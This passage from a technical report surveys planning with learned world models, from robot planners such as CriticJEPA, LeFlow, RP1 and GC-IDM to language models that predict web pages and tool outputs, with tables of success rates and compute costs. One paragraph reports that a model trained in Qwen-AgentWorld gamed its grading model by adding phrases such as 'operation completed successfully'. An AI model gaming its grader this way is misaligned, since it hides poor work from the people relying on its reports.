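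CriticJEPA therefore uses a separate network to propose plans that are aimed at the goal. Its training requires no rewards. It takes a recorded action sequence, treats the state that the robot reached as the goal, and teaches the network to produce that sequence from the start and the goal. The network learns by flow matching, which mixes random noise x₀ with the recorded action x₁,

x(τ) = (1 − τ)·x₀ + τ·x₁

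and trains the network to output the difference x₁ − x₀. If the noise is 0.2 and the recorded push is 1.0, the halfway point is 0.6 and the correct output is 0.8. To propose a plan, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its own outputs for four steps. Different noise leads to different plans.

CriticJEPA-0 generates 100 or 200 proposals at each level of the hierarchy, rolls them out in the frozen world model and picks the best. CriticJEPA-5 starts with fewer proposals and improves each with five gradient steps before choosing. During these steps, a penalty keeps every plan close to the original proposal:

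C_predicted(a) + (0.1 / d)·‖a − a_proposed‖²

where d is the number of values in the plan. The success rates in per cent were:

| Task | H-JEPA's own search | One proposal, no world model | CriticJEPA-0 | CriticJEPA-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, three levels | 67.6 | 44.7 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| AntMaze, new tasks | 74.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 | 92.0 |
| Cube, two levels | 49.3 | 100 | 100 | 92.0 |
| Cube, three levels | 48.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
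| Push-T, two levels | 43.3 | 34.7 | 52.0 | 57.3 |
| Push-T, three levels | 9.3 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 22.7 |
| Four rooms, three levels | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CriticJEPA-5 beat H-JEPA's search in every setting, with 13 to 79 times less planning compute. Only some of these results are evidence for using world models to choose plans. In the cube and four-rooms environments, the proposal network solved every task by itself, so it was already a good policy. On two-level Cube, the gradient steps lowered success. AntMaze is better evidence, because a single proposal did worse there than H-JEPA's search, and letting the world model choose among many proposals raised success by 34 percentage points.

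Giving H-JEPA's original search five times as many starting points at the lowest level did not help. With one of the AntMaze models, it solved 70 per cent of tasks, compared with 72 per cent before. With the same model, two gradient steps of CriticJEPA's refinement raised success from 84.0 to 94.7 per cent, but 20 steps raised it only to 90.7 per cent. MuZero's Atari scores had similarly levelled off as its searches grew.

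Alrasheed and colleagues used a world model to choose among proposals from the robot policy π0. When the system was given nearby sub-goals, choosing among eight proposals raised success from 65 to 77 per cent. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because π0 seldom proposed anything useful.

### Penalties and limits on the search

A planner can also penalize plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. PETS averaged the rewards predicted by five networks, and an uncertainty penalty also adds a cost when the networks disagree. Suppose they predict costs of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 for plan A, and 5, 5, 5, 6 and 4 for plan B. Plan A has the lower average, 4 compared with 5. Adding one standard deviation to each average gives 8.0 for A and 5.6 for B, so the planner chooses B.

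Tian and colleagues compared such a penalty with other remedies on Wall, always executing the final plan without replanning:

| Remedy | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the position readings and retrain | 82% |

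Disagreement among the five networks can't reveal an error they share. They presumably all learned from the same faulty readings, so they could make the same wrong prediction.

On the cube task, limiting the size of actions did not stop the search from finding misleading combinations of ordinary-sized actions, and it lowered the success rate from 64 to 61 per cent.

The round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions match its own predicted states. These world models predict one latent state for every five actions. A small extra network g looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. If s(t) is the planned sum, the mismatch over H predictions is

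r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ(t), ẑ(t+1)) − s(t)‖²

Suppose the five pushes in a plan add up to 20 cm, but the predicted states look like the result of pushing 8 cm. The 12 cm mismatch counts against the plan even if the predicted cup lands exactly on the coaster. The check compares sums because the order of the five pushes often doesn't affect where the cup ends up, so the network couldn't recover the individual pushes. The check also raised success with the cube from 64 to 79 per cent, but it brought no significant gain on the six combinations that lost few problems.

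Hierarchical planners need additional limits because the search can also exploit macro-actions. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a second level to a frozen LeWorldModel. On Push-T goals 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent. The lower level succeeded in 73.3 per cent of trials when the team gave it real future states as sub-goals, so it was not the main problem. But CEM could pick macro-actions that didn't correspond to any movement in the training data. The model predicted that these would lead close to the goal, but through sub-goals that the robot couldn't reach.

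The team then restricted the search to small variations on macro-actions from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 48.7 per cent, and to 64.0 per cent when the planner kept its first list of sub-goals instead of revising it. At 75 steps, the restricted search with replanning reached 32.7 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent for LeWorldModel alone. These figures come from the best of many settings, so they somewhat overstate performance.

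Retraining the model can also make it harder to exploit. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* tried adding the planner's own plans to the training data, with their true outcomes from the simulator, but this did not improve gradient-based planning. Adversarial training worked better. It shifts each recorded latent state z and action a slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model f to predict the recorded outcome anyway:

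minimize over the model's weights: max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z_next‖²

where the maximum is over small shifts δ. The predicted cost then changes more smoothly as the actions change, which leaves fewer false minima for the search to fall into. With this training, gradient descent matched or beat CEM on a range of simulated tasks.

### Better predictions without better plans

Improving a model's predictions may not improve the plans made with it. Alrasheed and colleagues made their predictor 81 times larger, which lowered its prediction error but did not let the planner reach any further ahead. They then replaced it with the real simulator, which makes no errors. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92 per cent for targets five steps away to 41 per cent for targets 20 steps away, compared with 40 per cent for the learned model at 20 steps. Perfect predictions added only one percentage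 point at that range because the distance to the target was a poor guide to progress.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares three saved versions of LeWorldModel in TwoRoom. The versions with more accurate one-step predictions planned better over short distances, but the least accurate version planned best over long distances.

A model can also predict well because it ignores what the planner needs. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on scenes with two balls, one that bounced by itself and one that the agent controlled. Distances between latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with the position of the bouncing ball, but no correlation with the position of the controlled ball. Planning failed, although the latent states had not collapsed.

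So low prediction error on recordings is not enough to show that a model is ready for planning. Engineers also have to execute the plans, and executing them after every round of the search shows when to stop searching. On Wall, the standard procedure for DINO-WM stops after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. With one replan, that procedure solved 88 per cent of the problems, even with the faulty model.

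## Can a language model serve as the world model for a planner?

The world models described so far learned what actions do from recordings that included those actions. A large language model, which predicts how a text continues, has trained on many descriptions of what people did and what happened as a result. For an agent that works on websites or in software, an action is already a few words, such as a command or the label of a button. An engineer can put those words into the prompt and ask what would happen next, without training an action-conditioned predictor.

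The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a text world model. The text it predicts may be a web page, the output of a command or a user's reply.

### Choosing one click on a shopping site

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built such a planner, called WebDreamer. Its main version uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for every step:

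1. Look at a screenshot of the current page, propose several actions and drop the irrelevant ones.
2. Describe how the page would change after each remaining action. If the horizon is longer than one step, propose a follow-up action and predict again.
3. Rate each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and average several such ratings.
4. Execute the action with the highest average, take a new screenshot and start again.

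In Gu and colleagues' example, the candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" scores 0.8, so WebDreamer does that. The table fills in the rest with invented predictions and ratings, for the task of opening the shop's list of external disks:

| Action | Predicted page | After an imagined second action | Five ratings | Score |
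|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Office Products" | Paper, printers, desks | Printer accessories | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Click "Electronics" | Cameras, computers, data storage | A list of external disks | 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Type "Disk" | Disks mixed with brake parts and records | The same results, sorted by price | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

WebDreamer is a form of model-predictive control that uses sentences in place of latent states. It doesn't need a separately designed objective, because the model that rates the predicted outcomes can judge them against the user's instruction. It never tests its predictions for the two actions it doesn't take.

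### Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), the first well-known system to plan with a language model as its world model. RAP solved puzzles using Monte Carlo tree search, with one language model as both agent and world model. The experiments mostly used LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta.

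One test was *Blocksworld*, in which the player has to restack blocks in a given order. A state is a written description of the stacks. The puzzle's rules supply the legal moves, and the language model predicts what each move changes. A move earns more reward if the model considers it likely and if the predicted state meets more of the goal's conditions. The baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps once from beginning to end. The success rates were:

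| Method | 2 moves needed | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP solved 64 per cent of all 201 puzzles, while GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 48 per cent. But GPT-4 lacked the help that RAP got from its search, which considered only legal moves and checked every predicted state against the goal.

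RAP's advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In these problems, a state is the values worked out so far, an action is a sub-question, and the prediction is the answer to that sub-question. LLaMA-33B solved 29.4 per cent of the problems with a single chain of thought and 48.6 per cent with ten iterations of RAP. But taking the most common answer from ten separate chains of thought gave 46.8 per cent, so most of the gain came from making ten attempts. Combining the answers from RAP's branches raised its score to 51.6 per cent. On PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, RAP raised the share of fully correct proofs from 64.8 to 78.8 per cent.

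### WebDreamer's results

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 233 tasks on copies of websites (VisualWebArena) and on 204 tasks on real websites. They compared it with an agent that acts directly and, on the copies, with a tree search that really clicks through the site and backtracks:

| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
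| Tree search on the site itself | 26.2% | – | – |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, untrained 7B model predicts | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predicts | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

Across all 437 tasks, WebDreamer with GPT-4o completed 118 and the direct agent 88. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although no single benchmark is large enough to rule chance out. Tree search on the site did slightly better where Gu and colleagues could run it, but to backtrack it has to reset the whole site and repeat its earlier actions. A real shop can't be reset this way after someone submits an order, which is the best argument for simulating a click first.

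Dreamer-7B shows that training can still help a small model. A program clicked, hovered and typed at random on web pages, and a larger model described how each page changed. After training on 3.1 million of these examples, Dreamer-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, did nearly as well as GPT-4o at predicting page changes for the planner.

Looking one step ahead worked best. With horizons of two and three steps, GPT-4o tended to predict follow-up clicks on links that were not on its own predicted page. Every candidate then seemed to lead towards success, so the scores no longer separated them.

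Later systems use similar loops for other software. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) simulates calls to software tools and revises its plan before executing any of them, while *Seer* (2026) predicts tool responses for research agents.

### Why text predictions are hard to score

Text has no measure of prediction error as good as the distance between a robot's predicted and real latent states. Two correct descriptions of a web page may share few words, while a single wrong digit in a price can ruin a prediction. Web pages are also long, and a click often changes only a small part of one, so Li and colleagues favour predicting only the changes on web pages and the complete next state in compact settings such as text games. After training on recorded games, language models predicted single steps in some structured text environments with about 99 per cent accuracy.

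Real software is much harder to predict. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to predict the output of seven kinds of environment, including command lines, code repositories, search engines and phone apps. Another language model compared each prediction with the real output and graded it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. File contents had to match exactly, but timestamps only had to be plausible.

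The best model scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 before this training and just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. No model scored above 38 on search engines, because predicting search results requires knowing what is on the web. During training, the model learned to exploit its grader by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions. The team countered this by basing part of the reward on exact checks by a program.

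Even deterministic code is hard to predict without running it. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) asked models to predict test results, error types, memory use and running time for real software projects. All the models, including frontier ones, performed modestly and inconsistently. *CWM* (2025) addresses this weakness with a Meta model trained on records of Python programs as they run, so that it learns how each line changes the program's variables.

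A language model can also write the world model as a program instead of predicting each state itself. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes work by Lehrach et al. in which a language model writes a complete simulator of a game and a planner searches it. A program gives the same answer every time, and engineers can test it against recorded moves. Li and colleagues recommend this approach for game rules and software tools whose behaviour can be written as code. It doesn't help predict how a customer will reply to an email.

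### Does the prediction itself help?

Gu and colleagues found that most of WebDreamer's advantage disappeared when GPT-4o rated actions without predictions. Removing a prediction also removes a piece of text about the action, so either loss could explain the result. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, separated the two effects in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. They used a planner that, like WebDreamer's, looks one step ahead, and changed only the note attached to each action.

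At 1,590 decision points, the planner had to choose among four actions. The table gives the percentage of optimal choices:

| Note attached to each action | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 27B | Gemma, 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its prediction for a different action | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The true results helped and the mismatched predictions hurt, so the notes did influence the scores. The models' own predictions made no detectable difference. Llama predicted success for 86 per cent of the impossible actions. In one case the agent was already at a garbage can with a CD on it and had to take the CD. Llama predicted that going to the garbage can would reveal the CD, and this useless move then scored higher than taking the CD. The two larger models predicted most failures correctly,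 but mainly when they already gave the impossible action the lowest score. Outside information did help Llama, whose accuracy rose by 5 points when it was given Qwen's predictions.

Over complete games, the picture changes. These are the percentages of 134 unseen games that each agent won:

| Agent | Qwen, 27B | Gemma, 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Scores bare actions | 81.3 | 70.9 |
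| Scores actions with reminders | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Scores actions with its own predictions | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Scores actions with true results | 88.8 | 77.6 |

For Qwen, adding predictions to the scoring step gained another 9 points, as much as adding the true results. But when the agent went to a place because it had predicted the missing object would be there, the prediction was right only 32 per cent of the time. Reminding the agent what it had last seen at each place, without any prediction, produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions help mostly by restating what the agent already knows, so that the scorer doesn't have to search a long history for it. For Gemma, the whole planner did no better than acting directly.

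### Agents that reason before they act

Most language agents have no separate simulator or scoring step. The model receives the task and the history, writes its reasoning and issues one action. Roboticists would call this a policy, but its reasoning can contain predictions, such as "if I change only this setting, the server will still reject the message". A strong reasoning model may therefore already do much of what WebDreamer's simulation and scoring steps were meant to add.

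There is little evidence on whether a simulator still helps a model that reasons at length before answering. WebDreamer's gains came from GPT-4o, which does not, and Chen and Chen ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that handle images and text an exact copy of the environment in which to try out actions. Two of the nine, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, do reason at length. Their average success on four kinds of game and robot task rose from 47 to 48 per cent for GPT-5 and from 41 to 43 per cent for GPT-5-mini. One of the other models stayed level and six got worse, with Llama 4 Maverick falling from 35 to 27 per cent.

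Prediction errors can't explain these results, because the simulator was exact. GPT-5 used it in only 21 per cent of tasks, and other models often kept replanning without making progress. Requiring the models to simulate before acting lowered average success further. But Qian and colleagues let each model decide what to simulate and how to interpret the result, and no search procedure compared the options systematically. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against giving a simulator to an agent that hasn't learned to use it than against tree search. GPT-5 did improve from 77 to 89 per cent on *Frozen Lake*, in which one wrong step can end the game. Simulation may be most useful to a strong model when mistakes are irreversible, and WebDreamer was built for such cases.

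Another option is to train the agent itself to predict. Qwen Team trained a model with 35 billion parameters to predict the next output of an environment, one step at a time and without using any tools. They then tested it as an ordinary agent, with no planner and no further training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
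| Gathering facts from the web (WideSearch) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL v4) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

After the training, 78.3 per cent of the explicit predictions in the agent's reasoning on the command-line tasks were right, up from 69.9 per cent. One task was to set up a mailing list. Before the training, the agent expected that specifying a delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown address before checking any route, and it fixed the list of addresses.

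This is good evidence that the training helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by improving predictions. Qwen Team did not compare it with an equal amount of other training. Chen and Chen cite two 2026 studies, by Che et al. and by Wang, in which much of the benefit of such training remained when the prediction targets were mismatched or had no content.

A language world model can also replace the real environment during training, as in Dreamer's imagination training. Qwen Team trained one search agent with a live search engine and another with a simulated one full of invented facts. After up to 60 training steps, the agent trained in simulation scored 50.3 on WideSearch, and the agent trained on live search scored 45.6. The simulator was told to leave full answers out of its search results, which taught the agent to open the pages and read them. With a simulator that had no such instructions,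 training on software tools slightly lowered the score on one benchmark, from 32.4 to 31.5. For programming, *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes SWE-World, which predicts test results instead of running the code. The whole training process, of which this simulator was one part, raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 6.2 to 52.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

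## How much does planning cost at each decision, and how far can it be cut?

A planner that searches has to run its world model many times before it acts, whether the model predicts latent states or web pages. For planners that sample action sequences, the time for one decision is roughly

time = candidates × rounds × horizon × time per prediction

Candidates are the action sequences in each round of the search. The time per prediction is an average because a graphics processor (GPU) makes many predictions at once. If the robot arm's planner evaluates 100 candidates of five pushes each per round and refines them over ten rounds, it needs 100 × 10 × 5 = 5,000 predictions. At 1 ms each, planning would take five seconds, and the arm wouldn't touch the cup during that time.

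### The rule applied to four planners

All four planners in the table use the cross-entropy method (CEM):

| World model | Candidates | Rounds | Horizon | Predictions per search | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 800 | 10 | 1 | 8,000 | 16 seconds on one RTX 4090 |
| Cosmos | 80 | 10 | 1 | 800 | 4 minutes on one RTX 4090 |
| RoboJEPA, real arm | 4,096 | 10 | 5 | 204,800 | Several seconds on many GPUs |
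| LeWorldModel | 300 | 30 | 5 | 45,000 | About 5 seconds on one L4 |

V-JEPA 2-AC takes 2 ms per prediction on a consumer graphics card, and Cosmos takes 300 ms on the same card. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor has 300 million parameters and outputs the features of the next image in one pass. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and generates video by diffusion, which takes several passes.

With the same 800 candidates as V-JEPA 2-AC, Cosmos would have needed 40 minutes to plan each movement, so Assran and colleagues gave it only a tenth as many. Planning the 18 movements of a pick-and-place attempt still took more than an hour, compared with about five minutes for V-JEPA 2-AC.

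The extra time did not produce better results. In the laboratory where the team tested both models, Cosmos reached the target position in 80 per cent of trials and V-JEPA 2-AC in all of them. Both grasped the box in 20 per cent of trials. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the cup in 60 per cent, and Cosmos never did. Cosmos's slow predictions forced the planner to search less, which may have contributed to its failures, so these results don't show that its predictions were worse.

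V-JEPA 2-AC keeps its search short by planning only one movement ahead. Planning five movements ahead with the same number of candidates would take about 80 seconds per decision. In practice it would probably take longer, because the planner would have to choose 35 numbers instead of seven and so would need more candidates.

RoboJEPA looks five steps ahead. On the real arm, the first search of an episode takes 15 rounds, or 307,200 predictions. Later searches warm-start from the previous plan and need only ten rounds, or 204,800 predictions, a third fewer. The arm executes two actions between searches. In the simulated kitchen, RoboJEPA used 1,024 candidates, which comes to 10,240 predictions for simple reaching and 51,200 for reaching around an obstacle.

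### What more GPUs can and cannot shorten

The candidates within a round don't depend on one another, so a planner can divide them among any number of GPUs. The rounds have to run in order, because each round samples around the best plans of the one before. The steps of an ordinary rollout also have to run in order, because each prediction is the input to the next. However many GPUs a planner has, it therefore has to wait for at least

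rounds × horizon

predictions in a row. That is 10 for V-JEPA 2-AC, 50 for RoboJEPA and 150 for LeWorldModel. Tree search is also hard to run in parallel, because each simulation uses the visit counts left by the previous ones.

*RoboJEPA* gives enough detail to estimate the planning time. The software assigns 16 candidates to each GPU, so running all 4,096 at once would need 256 GPUs. On one H200, a data-centre GPU, the billion-parameter model takes about 0.09 seconds to advance 16 rollouts by one step, so 50 consecutive steps take between four and five seconds. Putting fewer candidates on each GPU would make every step somewhat faster, but the 50 steps would still have to run in sequence. Beyond a certain point, extra GPUs let the planner consider more plans but don't produce an answer sooner.

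Better software can shorten each step. Before the team compiled the model, a step took 217 ms, and the GPU spent 31 per cent of that time waiting for the host computer to send the next small operation. Compiling the model merged many of these operations and cut the step to 97 ms. Storing numbers with eight bits saved another 10 per cent. A chip with much faster matrix multiplication would have a limited effect, because multiplication took up only about a quarter of the GPU's working time. Most of the rest went on attention, in which the model compares parts of the current scene with stored frames, and on many small operations.

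The planner also processes the latest camera images only once, then stores the intermediate results and shares them among all the candidates. Each further prediction requires processing only one new frame and one new action.

### Smaller states and cheaper rollouts

LeWorldModel reduces the last factor in the rule. It represents an image as one short vector, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC uses about 360,000 numbers and DINO-WM keeps separate features for each image patch. According to *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders. Each LeWorldModel prediction takes about 0.1 ms on an L4, a modest data-centre GPU, when the planner runs many test episodes at once.

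The smaller state reduces accuracy on some tasks but not others. In simulation, LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block (96 against 74 per cent) and at matching a pose with a two-jointed arm (86 against 79). It did worse at moving between two rooms (87 against 100) and at moving a cube (74 against 86). A compact state may omit something that a harder task needs, as it did in SLIM.

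Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, remove the horizon from the chain of predictions. Fast LeWorldModel predicts every future state directly from the present one and the actions up to that point:

ẑ(t+k) = G(z(t), a(t), …, a(t+k−1)), for k = 1, …, H

For the third state, the model therefore receives the current image's latent state and the first three actions. It computes all H predictions in parallel. During training, each of them has its own target:

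L = (1/H) Σ ‖ẑ(t+k) − z(t+k)‖²

The full loss also includes LeWorldModel's penalty against collapse. Since no prediction depends on another, errors don't compound within the horizon.

With the same CEM budget on one RTX 4090, the time spent running the world model fell from 19.7 to 4.1 seconds, a factor of 4.8. The whole search became only 2.1 times faster, falling from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds, because the other 12 seconds were spent encoding images, scoring candidates and moving data. Even an instantaneous world model would not have made the search three times faster. Average success on the four tasks rose from 85.8 to 90.5 per cent, with most of the gain in the two-room task.

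Predicting states directly also lets the planner check the model. The planner can predict the final state in one jump and again through an intermediate state, then penalize plans for which the two predictions disagree. This check raised average success to 92.0 per cent but lengthened the search to 25.7 seconds. The gain is small, and the check cannot detect an error that both predictions share.

### Fewer and better proposals

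The simplest way to reduce the cost is to stop sooner, which also gave better plans with DINO-WM on Wall.

A planner can also replace most of its samples with gradients. Sommer and Schilling tested Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a third as many rollouts as CEM, though each rollout also needed a backward pass to work out how to change the actions. With LeWorldModel and its ordinary latent distance, Adam matched CEM's 74 per cent success rate on the cube task and beat it on the two-room task, 94.7 per cent to 84.0. But gradient search depends heavily on its settings. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, a plainer version with default settings succeeded in 2.5 to 32 per cent of trials on the same four kinds of task.

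Another approach is to learn where good plans are likely to be. Huang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026), in *LeFlow*, trained a network to propose routes through LeWorldModel's latent space. It uses flow matching, as CriticJEPA's proposal network does, but proposes states instead of actions. LeFlow makes a decision in four stages:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image as the two ends of a route.
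2. Generate 64 different sets of four intermediate states, starting from random noise.
3. Use a second small network to estimate the actions that lead from each state to the next.
4. Roll out each of the 64 action sequences in the world model, and execute the one that ends closest to the goal.

The fourth stage is necessary because a generated route may include a step that no action can produce. LeFlow needs 64 × 1 × 5 = 320 predictions, compared with CEM's 45,000. Total time for 50 test episodes fell from 225 seconds to 16 in the two rooms and to 50 with the cube. Across the four tasks, LeFlow was 4.5 to 14.4 times faster. This speed-up is much smaller than the reduction in predictions, partly because the times include simulating and drawing the environment and because LeFlow also has to run its proposal network.

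How much the world model still contributes varies by task. Huang and colleagues compared LeFlow with a version that executed its first proposal without checking it. Both versions succeeded more than 99.5 per cent of the time on the two-room and cube tasks. On Push-T, the check raised success from 94.0 to 96.5 per cent, but 200 episodes are too few to establish a difference that small. On Reacher, the two-jointed arm, it raised success from 77.0 to 87.5 per cent. The proposal network had therefore become a good policy on most of the tasks, and the world model clearly helped only on Reacher.

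### Learning how to improve a plan

Sommer and Schilling's planner, RP1, keeps the rounds of a search but needs only one candidate. It replaces CEM's fixed update with a learned one. If a(k) is the current plan, v(k) the predicted number of steps left to the goal at the end of it, and g(k) the gradient of v with respect to the actions, then

a(k+1) = a(k) + f(a(k), v(k), g(k))

where f is a network with about 460,000 parameters.

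In the example of the cup that has to slide three units in two pushes, gradient descent started with each push at 0, where the slope was −6, and gradually approached the answer, 1.5. A network trained on many similar problems could learn to correct each push by a quarter of the slope, which would give 0 + 6/4 = 1.5 in one step. Real problems are less regular, so RP1 makes eight corrections and checks each result in the world model.

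Training adjusts f to lower the predicted number of steps left after these corrections. The world model stays frozen, and the gradients pass through its rollouts. RP1 uses nine rollouts per decision, one for the initial plan and one after each correction, while CEM uses 9,000.

On one H200, RP1 planned 13 times faster than CEM for one robot and 67 times faster for 50 robots at once. These speedups are smaller than the thousandfold reduction in rollouts because CEM can roll out its 300 candidates in parallel. For one robot, CEM needs 150 sequential predictions, while RP1 needs 9 × 5 = 45, plus the gradient calculations. With 50 robots, CEM has 15,000 candidates per round, more than the GPU can process at once, so the total amount of work has a greater effect on planning time.

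RP1 was also more successful than CEM at distant goals. With LeWorldModel, it reached 99.3 per cent of two-room goals 100 steps away, while CEM reached 73.0 per cent using the same learned estimate of the steps to the goal. On the cube task at the same distance, RP1 reached 85.3 per cent of goals and CEM reached 77.7 per cent.

However, learned planners are not reliably better than sampling. Sommer and Schilling also tested L2O-MPC, an earlier method that trains a network to imitate MPPI (the weighted-average search) with a larger budget. With 256 rollouts, it reached 92.7 per cent of the distant two-room goals using LeWorldModel, but only 46.7 per cent using PLDM. On the cube task with PLDM, it did no better than an arm that stood still.

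RP1 does little work at each decision, but it also required work beforehand. No training update used the simulator, but choosing which saved version of the planner to keep took 43,200 simulated episodes for each combination of task, world model and goal distance. At one minute per episode, a real arm would need 30 days of continuous operation to repeat this selection for one combination.

A planner trained inside a world model can also learn the model's errors. RP1 sometimes failed to grasp the cube because LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. Sommer and Schilling collected 3,600 new episodes with the trained planner, corrected the world model and retrained RP1. Success at 25 steps rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent. With PLDM, two rounds of correction raised it from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent.

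### Removing the search altogether

*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* introduces a goal-conditioned inverse dynamics model (GC-IDM), which chooses actions without rollouts. A network with 1.5 million parameters takes the current latent state, the goal's latent state and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. In this report's terms, GC-IDM is a policy, although it uses the world model's encoder.

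Its training examples come from the same recordings as the world model. Take any moment t in a recording, treat the state h steps later as the goal, and train the network π to output the action that came next:

L = ‖π(z(t), z(t+h), h) − a(t)‖²

If a recording shows the cup reaching the coaster 20 steps after a small push to the right, the network learns that this push is a sensible first move towards that goal. Training takes about 20 minutes per environment on one GPU.

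An earlier version tried to do without this learning. It drew a straight line in latent space from the current state to the goal and used a network to infer the actions between neighbouring points. The network could recover actions from real pairs of consecutive states almost perfectly, but the plans were poor. A point on the line may not correspond to any possible state. In the grid example, the point halfway between two places on opposite sides of the wall lies inside the wall. LeFlow avoids this problem by learning its routes from recordings, and GC-IDM avoids it by not needing a route.

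GC-IDM reduced planning time by a factor of 104 to 130. Most of the tests ran on L4 GPUs, but the cube task used an A100. Whole episodes ran 33 to 40 times faster in the two-room and Push-T tasks but only about eight times faster in Reacher, where simulation took most of the remaining time.

Across 200 episodes per task, GC-IDM did clearly better than CEM on three tasks and about equally well on Push-T. More search did not close the gap on those three tasks. With 12 budgets ranging from 60 to 30,000 rollouts, CEM never exceeded 86 per cent on the two-room task, 68 per cent on the cube task or 76 per cent on Reacher. On Push-T, CEM's best budget reached 90 per cent, above GC-IDM's 84.2 per cent, but required 35 times as much computation.

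GC-IDM received a new image before every action, while CEM executed 25 actions between images, so some of GC-IDM's higher success may come from more frequent feedback. But the reported speed-up already spreads the time for each CEM search over those 25 actions. If CEM had searched before every action, it would have been about 3,000 times slower than GC-IDM.

### How the methods compare

The table compares each method with a CEM planner tested in the same paper, on the same kind of world model. The first number in each cell is CEM's success rate in per cent, and the second is the new method's:

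| Method | Reported speed-up | Two rooms | Push-T | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast LeWorldModel | 2.1 times | 87 → 98 | 96 → 96 | 86 → 88 | 74 → 80 |
| LeFlow | 4.5 to 14.4 times | 82 → 100 | 89 → 95 | 68 → 87 | 73 → 100 |
| RP1, goals 25 steps away | 13 times alone, 67 times for 50 robots | 100 → 100 | – | 99 → 100 | 80 → 93 |
| GC-IDM | 104 to 130 times | 84 → 100 | 83 → 84 | 70 → 100 | 67 → 99 |

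For RP1, the first number is CEM's result with whichever objective did better, latent distance or the learned number of steps. RP1's speed-up is for the cube task only.

The rows can't be ranked against one another. CEM's success on Reacher ranges from 68 to 99 per cent because the papers use different objectives and test conditions. LeFlow's speed-up is for whole test runs, including the simulator, while the other three are for planning alone.

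All four tasks are small simulations with one or two moving objects, and the recordings cover them thoroughly. The cube task is also easier than its scores suggest, since Sommer and Schilling found that an arm that did nothing succeeded in 56 per cent of trials with goals 25 steps away. These results are strong evidence that such tasks don't need thousands of rollouts, but much weaker evidence that a real arm in an unfamiliar kitchen would allow the same savings.

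### Paying for the search in advance

GC-IDM uses amortised planning, which trains a network to output in one or a few passes what a search would have found. Dreamer's policy also acts without search, and MuZero's policy needed only one simulation per move to play Atari well. RP1 and LeFlow amortise part of the search and still run a few rollouts per decision.

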